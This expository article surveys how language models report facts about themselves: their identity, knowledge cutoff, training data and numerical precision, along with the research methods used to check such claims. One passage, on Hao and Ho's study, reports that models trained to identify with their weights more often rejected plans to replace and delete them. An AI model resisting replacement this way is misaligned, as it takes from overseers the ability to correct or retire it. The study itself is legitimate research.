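*Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026) describes a public question session in which Moonshot gave a different explanation. The team said that K2.5 will very probably call itself Kimi if it has a suitable system prompt. Without one, its answer reflects its early training data, in which Moonshot had increased the share of recent coding text from the internet. That text often mentions Claude, presumably because many programmers use it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's documentation, records that the company removed the default system prompt on 29 January because it might confuse users. Anyone who then ran the model without adding a system prompt would get whatever name the weights produced.

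Kimi would say "Claude" under either explanation, so the answer does little to decide between them. Kimi gives this answer consistently, which suggests a specific source, but that source could also be a large body of coding text about Claude. Some of that text may be Claude output that programmers posted online, in which case Moonshot could have trained on it without collecting it from Claude. Claude models also sometimes call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, which is weak evidence that Anthropic distilled those models.

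A correct name isn't good evidence that a developer avoided distillation either, because the developer can train the model to stop giving a wrong name. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for example by asking what a sign in a future museum would say about the model's creator. Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, but its successor K2.6 did so in 11%. Krishna and Jain suspect that newer versions have had more identity training. They call their evidence about distillation only correlational, and some of their questions invited fiction, which makes a wrong answer harder to interpret.

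In a later dispute, in July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with output from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee joked that creating a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The short gap is a good argument against Moonshot having built all of K3 from Fable's output, but a weaker one against its having used some in a late round of training. Fable 5 came out months after K2.5, so it can't explain K2.5's answers.

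A model's claim to be Claude might be true. In September, Anthropic alleged that Chinese developers had sent their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the replies as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek over the allegation. But secret routing couldn't explain why a copy of Moonshot's published Kimi weights, running on someone else's computer, would also claim to be Claude. Investigators could settle what Moonshot did from account logs and training records, but not from Kimi's answers.

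### Facts about a model and facts about "me"

A model may answer "Who are you?" correctly only because it has learned which words follow that question. Kokotajlo's idea of self-location requires more. A model that has learned that Kimi should answer questions about tides in verse can tell a user so. If it has also identified itself as Kimi, it will answer those questions in verse.

In 2022, Kokotajlo proposed three ways to test for this. The simplest is to ask the model, directly or indirectly. Kokotajlo gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 the start of a passage and told it that an editor had inserted one word after "Queensland". The word was "Human" if a person was reading the passage and "LLM" if the passage was being used to train a language model. The model inserted both words, in the wrong place. Kokotajlo admits that the failure is hard to interpret, because the passage was a prompt and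 not training text, so neither word was right.

Another test uses facts that happen to be in the training data. Suppose an engineer says in an interview that a company's next model will train on text in which "redacted for privacy" replaces the details of anyone who requests it. Several people then write on a forum that they have made the request. Researchers can give the model the start of a sentence about where one of these people lives, and check whether "redacted for privacy" became much more probable after the model trained on that person's post. If it did, the model has applied a fact about the company's next model to its own predictions. The evidence would be stronger if the phrase didn't become more probable for people who had asked every company except this one.

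The most controlled test uses a table of arbitrary instructions, such as this invented row.

| Prompt | Next word in ordinary text | Next word for model A | Next word for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper opened the | door | violin | cabbage |

Model A trains on many rows like this, and researchers test it with the prompts only at the end. If it writes "violin", it has used the fact about model A as a fact about itself. If it writes "cabbage", it has mistaken itself for model B. If it writes "door", it either hasn't made the connection or is hiding that it has. Harder rows describe the models without naming them, so each model has to work out which description fits it.

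A model can make this connection under the wrong name. In the word-pairing experiment, the models' preferences followed whatever name the system prompt gave them, even when it was false.

Training can also change what a model treats as "I". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights. Other versions learned to define it as the running process, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. They removed anything that stated or implied what the model should want or do, but the versions that identified with their weights still became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete those weights.

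Hao and Ho also asked the models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self. The versions that identified with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, those that identified with the running process never did, and the original models did so less than 1% of the time. Whether a model counts another running copy as itself therefore depends partly on a convention it learned. The choices show that a statement about "I" can affect behaviour, but not that the model discovered for itself what it was.

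### Forty one-word answers

An outsider can often identify a model without asking its name. Parikh used 96 questions, such as "Name a smell" and "Name a bird", each with an instruction to reply in one word. Models give the same answer to many of the questions, but each has some unusual answers that it tends to repeat. If most models answer "lavender" for a smell and one answers "petrichor", that model will probably give the same answer again.

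Parikh asked 94 models each question about eight times and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, the method gives each candidate *m* a score based on how often it has given the same answers before:

score(*m*) = Σ log [(*n*ₘ(*c*, *a*) + 0.1) / (*N*ₘ(*c*) + 0.1*V*(*c*))]

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers. For answer *a* to question *c*, *n*ₘ(*c*, *a*) is how many times the candidate has given that answer, and *N*ₘ(*c*) is how many of the candidate's answers to the question are on record. *V*(*c*) is the number of different answers to the question from all the models, plus one. The fraction estimates the probability that the candidate would give the answer. Adding 0.1 to each count keeps one answer from ruling out a candidate that has never given it before.

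Suppose an unknown model's answers are "petrichor", "blue" and "heron". Each of the two candidates has eight recorded answers per question, and *V* is 20 for every question. The denominator is then 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.

| Answer | Times A has given it | Times B has given it | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrichor | 6 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Blue | 7 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
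| Heron | 1 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

With natural logarithms, the scores are

A: log 0.61 + log 0.71 + log 0.11 ≈ −3.04

B: log 0.01 + log 0.81 + log 0.41 ≈ −5.71

A has the higher score, and the three answers are about 14 times as probable from A as from B. "Blue" hardly matters because both models usually give it. "Heron" is evidence for B, but "petrichor" is stronger evidence for A.

A simpler method is to count how often the unknown model gives each candidate's favourite answer. If heron is B's favourite bird but not A's, this produces a tie, because two of the three answers match A's favourites and two match B's. In Parikh's comparison on 66 of the questions, the scoring formula identified the right model from forty answers 92% of the time, while counting favourites did so 76% of the time.

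On the full set of questions, accuracy rose quickly with the number of answers.

| One-word answers | Right model out of 94 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. The test answers were separate from those used for the counts, though both sets came from the same collection runs. The method also correctly identified all ten models in a test on another host, where Parikh hid the models' names until the scoring was finished.

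System prompts made identification somewhat harder. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions twice each and tried to pick out each model from all 94. Accuracy was 98% without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86% with a prompt that made the model "Ava, a friendly assistant". Across tests of different lengths, the two prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. A one-line prompt can change the name a model gives, but it evidently doesn't change most of the model's habits.

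### When the label is wrong

Customers have a practical reason to check which model they are using, because the company running it may not be the one that made it. An endpoint is an address where a customer's software sends requests for a particular model. Model Equality Testing, an earlier method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares an endpoint's answers with answers from the published weights and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They found such a difference at 11 of 31 endpoints offering Llama models.

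Such a test can detect a difference without showing its cause. The provider may have swapped the model, compressed its weights or added a system prompt. According to work that Parikh cites, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected endpoints that served the claimed model 67% of the time when the provider had added a prompt. Identification matches the answers to the most similar known model, so small changes affect it less.

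In October 2026, Parikh audited 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter for $7.20. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 endpoints and didn't match at four. Of those 92, 18 still differed detectably from other endpoints for the same model, so an equality test would have counted them as failures. One source of these differences was whether the model reasoned before answering.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Rank of the advertised model among 94 | Likely explanation |
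|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Reasoning turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Unresolved |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Unresolved |

The endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave its name as Gemma 4, a Google model, in two of three replies. Two other Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time. The first endpoint also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, exactly as Gemma 4's own providers did, whereas Maverick should have used 15, 40 and 21. Parikh concludes that the endpoint was running Gemma 4, which means that the model named itself correctly in those two replies and the label was wrong.

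Many customers may have used this endpoint without choosing it, since OpenRouter apparently sent it four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick on the day of the audit. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts, which OpenRouter reproduced from its own records. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

The model's statement is persuasive here because the one-word answers and the token counts agree with it. The name a model gave itself was less useful at the other two suspect endpoints. The one sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself DeepSeek in its replies, but its written reasoning included "You are a large language model, trained by Google". This is weak evidence because models often invent instructions. When Parikh repeated the test, the closest match also changed from Qwen to Grok 4.5. The Mistral endpoint's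 replies named Mistral AI as its developer, which would be true of either release.

### Similar answers and common descent

The method always picks one of the models it has on record, so it identifies an unfamiliar model as the recorded one it most resembles. Parikh didn't test whether the method could detect that a model wasn't on record. A dishonest provider who knew the questions could also send only those questions to the genuine model, or train a cheaper model to imitate its answers.

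Even a very close match can't establish that one model descends from another. The company Writer hasn't said which model, if any, it built Palmyra X5 from. Among the 94 models, Palmyra and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match. We would expect this if Writer had fine-tuned Qwen, but the two could also have trained on similar data or on output from the same third model. Palmyra also appears to receive added text with each request, which may affect its answers. The same ambiguity would apply if Kimi's one-word answers resembled Claude's, though the resemblance would be a good reason to check the developer's training records.

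## When its training data end

A developer's records also show when a model's training data end. The model has no access to those records, but the end of the data, unlike the model's name, directly affects its weights. Another six months of news would normally produce different weights, so the weights hold at least some information about the date. It's less clear whether the model's answer depends on that information when someone asks when its data end.

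People use the word "cutoff" for several dates. The stated cutoff is the one the developer publishes. The reliable cutoff is the date up to which the model knows about events well, which someone has to measure. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. A developer may publish more than one date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the company also gives February 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge.

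### Finding the drop

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* to measure models' reliable cutoffs by testing them on dated news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model, DeepSeek V3, draft about 8,400 questions from the most widely reported stories. They reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week of news, whose answers would have been very hard to predict. For example, they kept a question about the date of Adan Canto's death (8 January 2024) and rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

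Each model answered all the questions, with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. DeepSeek V3 scored every answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two people.

The last step is to find the dates at which the average score changes abruptly. The algorithm divides the timeline into segments and, in its simplest form, minimises

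Σ(score − average score in its segment)² + penalty × number of changes

Suppose a model's average scores over six months are 1.7, 1.5, 1.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Position of the change | Squared error | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| After the second month | 1.51 | 2.01 |
| After the third month | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The algorithm puts the change after the third month. A second change could reduce the error by at most 0.04, which is less than the penalty, so the algorithm doesn't add one.

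The score can drop even when the model has the knowledge, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues therefore also counted refusals.

### Three models

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured drops | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
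| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |

Grok-4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024. Its score then fell in two steps close together, while its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The measurement agrees with the date from its developer, xAI, but the model's own answer was a year too early. (The paper's table gives that answer as October 2023, not November.)

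GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, though *Re-Search* (2026) lists its documented cutoff as June 2024. The model did poorly even on earlier events, so OpenAI may well have included text from 2024 that left little usable knowledge. But the model's own answer of September 2021 can't be right, because its score didn't drop then and it continued to answer questions about events from the next two years.

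Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The later drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one may mark the end of an initial round of training, after which Anthropic added newer text more selectively.

Their own results give a reason to doubt this. Ten other models, from eight other companies, also have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a round of training in the same week. A better explanation would be that the questions got harder from that point on, or that a data source many companies use changed, although Grok-4 and GPT-4o don't show the drop.

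### Models from 2026

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the measured end of the model's training data.

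| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The match for Haiku 4.5 is weaker evidence than it appears. Its accuracy fell from 37.0% to 27.2% on questions where guessing would score 25%, and resampling the questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. Haiku 5.5's date is more stable, but its accuracy had been declining since October 2025, so no single month describes the end of its knowledge well.

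GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge seems to extend past its stated cutoff, though resampling gave dates as early as March. One possible reason, given in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), is that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Data from later stages can add newer information.

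### One model, several cutoffs

The measured date also depends on what researchers ask about. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. On news questions, both models' scores last dropped in September 2023. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) told models only the month and asked them to recall which way a market outcome had gone. Llama 3.1's recall lasted up to Meta's date, though some other models' recall ended up to eight months before their stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for exact figures, such as a month's inflation rate or a company's share price. Llama 3.3's accuracy on these fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021.

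Parts of the training data can also have different cutoffs, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted them. The measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens)]

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, and better predictions bring the perplexity closer to 1. Cheng and colleagues took the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles had the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

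The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions of Wikipedia pages from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were pre-2023 versions. Web crawls from 2023 still contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences.

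Deliberate duplicates can have the opposite effect. The Pythia developers trained their models on a dataset containing three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the models' effective cutoff was exactly that month. The models they trained on a version without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff.

Cheng and colleagues could confirm these causes because the training data were public. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, explains in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they also analysed closed models but couldn't verify the results.

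### Why models name dates that are too early

Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models with both a stated and a self-reported cutoff. The self-reported cutoff was earlier than the stated one for 17 models, the same for six, and later for none. Random guessing wouldn't produce such a one-sided pattern.

One common explanation is that people keep writing about events for years, so training data contain little about the last few months before a cutoff. Models do seem to know recent things less well. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words and found that accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher for each year a word had been around before the cutoff, after allowing for how often the word appeared in a reference collection of texts. But these results measure what models know, so they don't show that models use their thinner knowledge of recent months to name a date. Thin coverage of those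 months could also hardly make GPT-OSS-120B wrong by almost three years.

Another explanation is that models repeat the cutoffs of older models, which appear widely in web text and in training examples generated by other assistants. The dates are good circumstantial evidence for this. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat 3.5 gave that date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. Grok-3, Grok-4, Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Ministral 8B all appear in the table with October 2023, the stated cutoff of GPT-4o. Their last measured drops range from January 2023 to January 2025, so they are unlikely to have reached the same date by examining their own knowledge. However, Pęzik and colleagues didn't trace these answers to particular training text.

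In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on examples of good replies. With the original examples, the model gave the current year as 2023. When the researchers shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly the same amount, even when this meant answering 2223. A model may learn the training cutoff it reports from examples in the same way, though the experiment didn't test this.

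Sometimes the instructions give the wrong date. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin, reported in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and attributed the date to its system prompt. OpenAI's documentation gives 31 August 2025. Another forum member reproduced the error, and a third got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, but it concerns only one model.

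A false cutoff can also affect which facts a model states. GPT-5.4 declined to "state reliably" anything after June 2024. Paleka and colleagues found a possible case of the opposite effect in GPT-4o. The model said there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, but when the system prompt changed its cutoff from October to November, it correctly said they had met on 15 November. The researchers note that this could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November meeting in October.

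### Could a model date itself?

A model could try to estimate its cutoff by recalling events month by month and noting when it can no longer do so easily. An experiment by Qian and colleagues comes close to testing this. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, from 1999 to 2026, and asked models to choose the right value for each. In a separate question, each option paired a value with a claim either to know it or to be guessing.

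GPT-5 said it knew only 38% of the facts. When the previous month's figure would have been the wrong answer, it chose the right value 76% of the time. Even when it said it didn't know, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Its claims about which facts it knew were therefore a poor guide to what it had learned.

The timing of its claims was much better. They stopped in the third quarter of 2024, the quarter of both its stated cutoff and its drop in accuracy. But GPT-5 could have matched that timing without examining what it knew. If it had learned its stated cutoff, it might deny knowing anything later, and its answers about its own knowledge would only reflect the date it had been taught. Llama 3.3 70B may have done something similar when it claimed to know figures up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

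Van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to estimate the date that doesn't depend on such claims. They gave models phrases like "In 2019 there", varying the year, and compared the probability of past-tense verbs such as "was" with that of "is" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less probable as an estimate of when the training data end. Across 13 models without assistant training, this estimate was off by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method.

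But when a model states the year, it doesn't seem to draw on this trace, even though the information is in its weights. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt, a version of OLMo 2 trained to use such prompts stated the new year in 94.6% of 351 cases. The year implied by its verbs matched the new one in only 1.7%. Training a model to report the year its verb tenses imply would show whether it can access this information.

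Even a model that could do this perfectly would find only roughly where its knowledge thins out. It couldn't identify the last document in its training data, which might have had almost no effect on the weights. It could also place the end too late if people had written about an event in advance, as they do with elections and the Olympics. To correct for thin coverage of the last months, it would need to know how far the apparent cutoff usually falls before the real one, which researchers have to measure on models with known cutoffs.

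### Was this document in the data?

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. One popular test is to give the model the beginning of the text and see whether it continues word for word. A long exact match is very unlikely to happen by chance, but it doesn't prove that the text was in the training data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model can complete passages that were removed from its training data. They trained a model from scratch and looked for 50-token passages in its training data whose second half it could reproduce exactly from the first. They then removed every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of them. With a stricter filter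 that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Some of the passages had survived in slightly different copies or in shorter fragments. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately make a model complete a text by fine-tuning it on data that contained only short fragments of that text. A failed completion proves little either, because models memorise only some of what they train on.

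A model's activations might show whether it was trained on a text, even if its answers don't. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), Dai, Hu and colleagues trained probes to distinguish texts in a model's training data from texts outside it. On Wikipedia text and Qwen2-7B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The texts outside the training data were all newer, so the probe may have partly detected their age. But it did much better than a classifier given only the texts' words, so it wasn't relying on wording alone. The researchers also tested probes on Tulu 3, using conversations from its later training and similar ones that its developers had left out. The best probes scored only 0.55 and 0.61.

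Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found only a weak trace of individual examples. Their probes distinguished training stages well when each stage covered different people. When every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, the probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That signal disappeared after further training on all the data mixed together.

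The kind of training matters too. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to maths problems. Afterwards, its activations contained more information about the words of those solutions than about the words of solutions to problems it hadn't trained on, and more of that information reached its output. In another experiment, the model received rewards only for correct results and never trained on the written solutions. Its behaviour on those problems changed, but tests based on the probability it assigned to the solutions were no better at detecting that it had trained on the problems.

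A model that says it remembers reading a book may have learned about it only from reviews, summaries and quotations, so the claim does not prove that the book was in its training data. The developer's list of training documents is much better evidence, provided it also covers copies and long extracts.

### Histories that end in the same weights

As with the two data centres, a model can't distinguish between training histories that lead to the same weights. The same text gives the model the same tokens whether the developer got it from a licensed archive or a pirate site, so the model can't tell which copy the developer used, when the developer downloaded it or whether anyone gave permission. The weights also hold no information about documents that a filter removed before training, or about separate trial runs that the developer abandoned.

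The order of the data can leave a trace, but not at every scale. Models usually train on batches of examples. In the simplest method, each step changes the weights by

−η × (1/*B*) Σ*g*ᵢ

where *B* is the number of examples in the batch, *g*ᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the error on example *i*, and η sets the size of the step. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives the same total, apart from rounding. The order of examples within a batch therefore makes no difference to the weights, while the order of the batches can.

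A model's weights don't always determine its stated cutoff. Suppose one developer collects text until June, but a filter removes everything from after April, and another developer stops collecting in April. If they train on the same text in the same way, they get the same model. The first could honestly state a cutoff of June and the second a cutoff of April, and nothing in the weights would show which developer had made the model.

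## What numerical precision it runs at

Two companies may run identical weights at different numerical precisions. Precision is how finely the computer distinguishes one number from another, and lower precision takes less memory and usually runs faster. Precision and the choice of data centre are both facts about infrastructure, but precision normally changes the numbers that the model computes, so it can have detectable effects.

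### Rounding one number

Suppose that one of a model's weights is 0.2, and that the largest weight in its group is 1.

| Format | Value it keeps for 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point (fp32) | 0.200000003 |
| 16-bit floating point (fp16) | 0.19995 |
| bfloat16 (bf16) | 0.20020 |
| 8-bit integer, 127 steps from 0 to 1 | 0.19685 |
| 4-bit integer, 15 steps | 0.2 |
| 3-bit integer, 4 steps | 0.25 |

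The floating-point formats work like scientific notation but keep different numbers of binary digits after the leading one: 23 for fp32, 10 for fp16 and 7 for bf16. The integer formats divide the range into equal steps and store only the number of the nearest step, and each group of values shares a scale. Converting a model to one of these coarser formats is called quantisation. The 4-bit format can store 0.2 exactly only because 0.2 is 3/15, and it usually rounds much more coarsely than the 8-bit format.

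Computers also round while they calculate. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer that rounds to a whole number after every addition. It adds 100.4 and 0.4 to get 101, then adds 0.5 to get 102. If it adds 0.4 and 0.5 first, it gets 1, then adds 100.4 to get 101. Two runs with the same weights can therefore differ in precision. Every bf16 number has an exact fp32 equivalent, so converting a bf16 model to fp32 changes the precision of its arithmetic without changing its weights.

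### A trace that models don't report

Models are bad at answering questions about their own precision. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models about their size and quantisation and got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether models can tell what precision they run at. (Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment.) The researchers took four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and compared the 16-bit version of each with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made by several quantisation methods. They asked each version whether it had been modified internally, whether its weights were quantised, and whether each weight used 16, 8 or 4 bits.

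The 8-bit and 16-bit versions gave similar answers. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B was more likely to say it was quantised, but the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Answers also varied widely between quantisation methods. Izawa and colleagues think the changes came from a general loss of ability. Giving a model one of its own earlier replies as evidence didn't help it identify its precision.

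They then trained probes to find out where the information was. One set used the 16-bit model's activations as it processed the three versions' replies. These probes identified the version just under 40% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Another set used each version's own activations as it processed the same prompt. These probes did no better than guessing at the input layer, which wasn't quantised, but were right nearly 100% of the time after the first quantised layer.

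The activations therefore contain information about precision, but the text contains very little of it. After training on text, a model that saw replies from all three versions side by side picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. With a single reply, training raised accuracy only from 33% to about 38%. A deployed model normally has only its own replies to judge from.

Training on the activations worked much better. Izawa and colleagues trained a single adapter, attached to all three versions of a model, to answer with the correct number of bits. The prompts were identical, so only differences between the versions could indicate the right answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%, including on new wordings of the question. As a control, they attached an adapter to three identical 16-bit copies labelled as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit. Its accuracy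 never rose above 33%, because there were no differences between the copies to learn from.

### Naming a trace and sensing damage

The adapter failed on versions quantised by methods that weren't in its training. It classified every 8-bit version made by such a method as 16-bit. Even with the method used in training, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed how many weights shared a scale. Training on two methods instead of one didn't solve the problem.

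Training fitted the adapter to match each of three activation patterns to a name. It could do this without representing what the patterns had in common, which was that they all came from rounded weights. A new method rounds the weights differently and produces another pattern, which nothing in the training links to the right name. Other questions gave similar results. After the training, the quantised versions more often answered that they were quantised, but so did the 16-bit versions.

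Even a correct name would be weak evidence of the model's condition. The table shows how much quantisation changed scores in Izawa and colleagues' experiments on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Quantisation method | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, 8-bit | GPTQ | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, 8-bit | AWQ | −18.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit | GPTQ | −1.3 points |
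| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit | Rounding to the nearest step | −43.3 points |

Both versions of Qwen run at 4-bit precision, but one performs nearly as well as the original and the other has lost most of its score. If a model had a general sense of its own condition, it would have to differ between these two versions, even though "4-bit" is the correct answer for both.

Models do respond to the severity of some other disturbances. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed their activations. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest random noise, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time, and the rate generally rose with the amount of noise. Izawa and colleagues suggest that a model could detect quantisation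 in a similar way, by memorising its normal state and reporting departures from it. But the model would have to keep that memory in its weights, which quantisation also changes.

### Building a sensor

In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) added a component to the model solely to detect precision. They tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in nine formats from fp32 down to 2-bit integers. The unmodified Qwen named the right format 11.5% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. The three floating-point formats were the hardest to tell apart, because the developers had released both models in bf16 and the weights were almost identical in all three formats. A probe distinguished them only 60% of the time at the first layer and no better than chance by the middle of the network.

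To build the sensor, Dai and Fan took an unused token from the model's vocabulary and placed it near the start of every conversation. They chose the numbers that represent it so that each format would round them differently. The next table shows how the real integer formats round four fractions of the largest number in a group.

| Fraction | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
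| 1/5 | moved | moved | kept | kept | moved | kept |
| 1/4 | moved | kept | moved | moved | kept | kept |
| 1/8 | moved | kept | moved | moved | moved | moved |
| 3/7 | moved | moved | moved | kept | moved | kept |

"Kept" means the number changed by less than 0.03% of the largest number. No two columns are the same, so these four fractions identify all six formats. For the floating-point formats, Dai and Fan added numbers with a small extra part that only the more precise formats can represent.

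An added attention head then carries this signal to the rest of the conversation. In Qwen, it gives the special token an attention score of about 55 and every other token about −55. Even with 1,700 other tokens, their combined share of the head's attention is only about

1,700 × e^(−110) ≈ 3 × 10^(−45)

The head therefore passes on almost nothing except the signal, which it writes into every later token as one of nine codes. In each later layer, 256 added neurons learn to turn the code into words when someone asks about precision. Dai and Fan trained only these neurons and left all the weights the model already used unchanged.

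With the sensor, Qwen chose the right format in 99.9% of 3,128 trials and Llama in 98.9%. The questions were in six languages, and some came after long documents. When the models could answer freely, Qwen named the right format 86% of the time and Llama 99%. In nearly all its other answers, Qwen named no format. Neither model's accuracy on maths problems changed significantly.

Neurons trained without the special token and attention head scored only 61%. An early version that had both scored 100% in a simulation but misreported three of the nine formats in the real software, because it had learned to rely on other traces of the format, which the simulation didn't reproduce exactly. Dai and Fan solved this by swapping in the code for a different format in half the training examples and rewarding the model for reporting the code. Tang and colleagues' training with overwritten neurons, described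 earlier, prevents the same kind of shortcut.

### What the report depends on

Dai and Fan tested whether the reports came from the sensor by removing the code and leaving every token in place. They had lost the original trained neurons, so they used a retrained set for each model. Correct answers fell from 216 out of 216 to 71 for Qwen and 58 for Llama; guessing would give 24. The models still answered in the form "Precision: fp16", but usually named the wrong format. They could identify some of the coarsest formats without the code because these leave strong traces elsewhere.

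Replacing the code with another format's made the models name that format in 86% to 87% of trials, except when they were running at 2 bits. The reports therefore depend on the code. But the code is reliable only when the token and the first few layers use the same format. When Dai and Fan stored the token in one format and the rest of the model in another, the answers were mostly wrong or changed after retraining.

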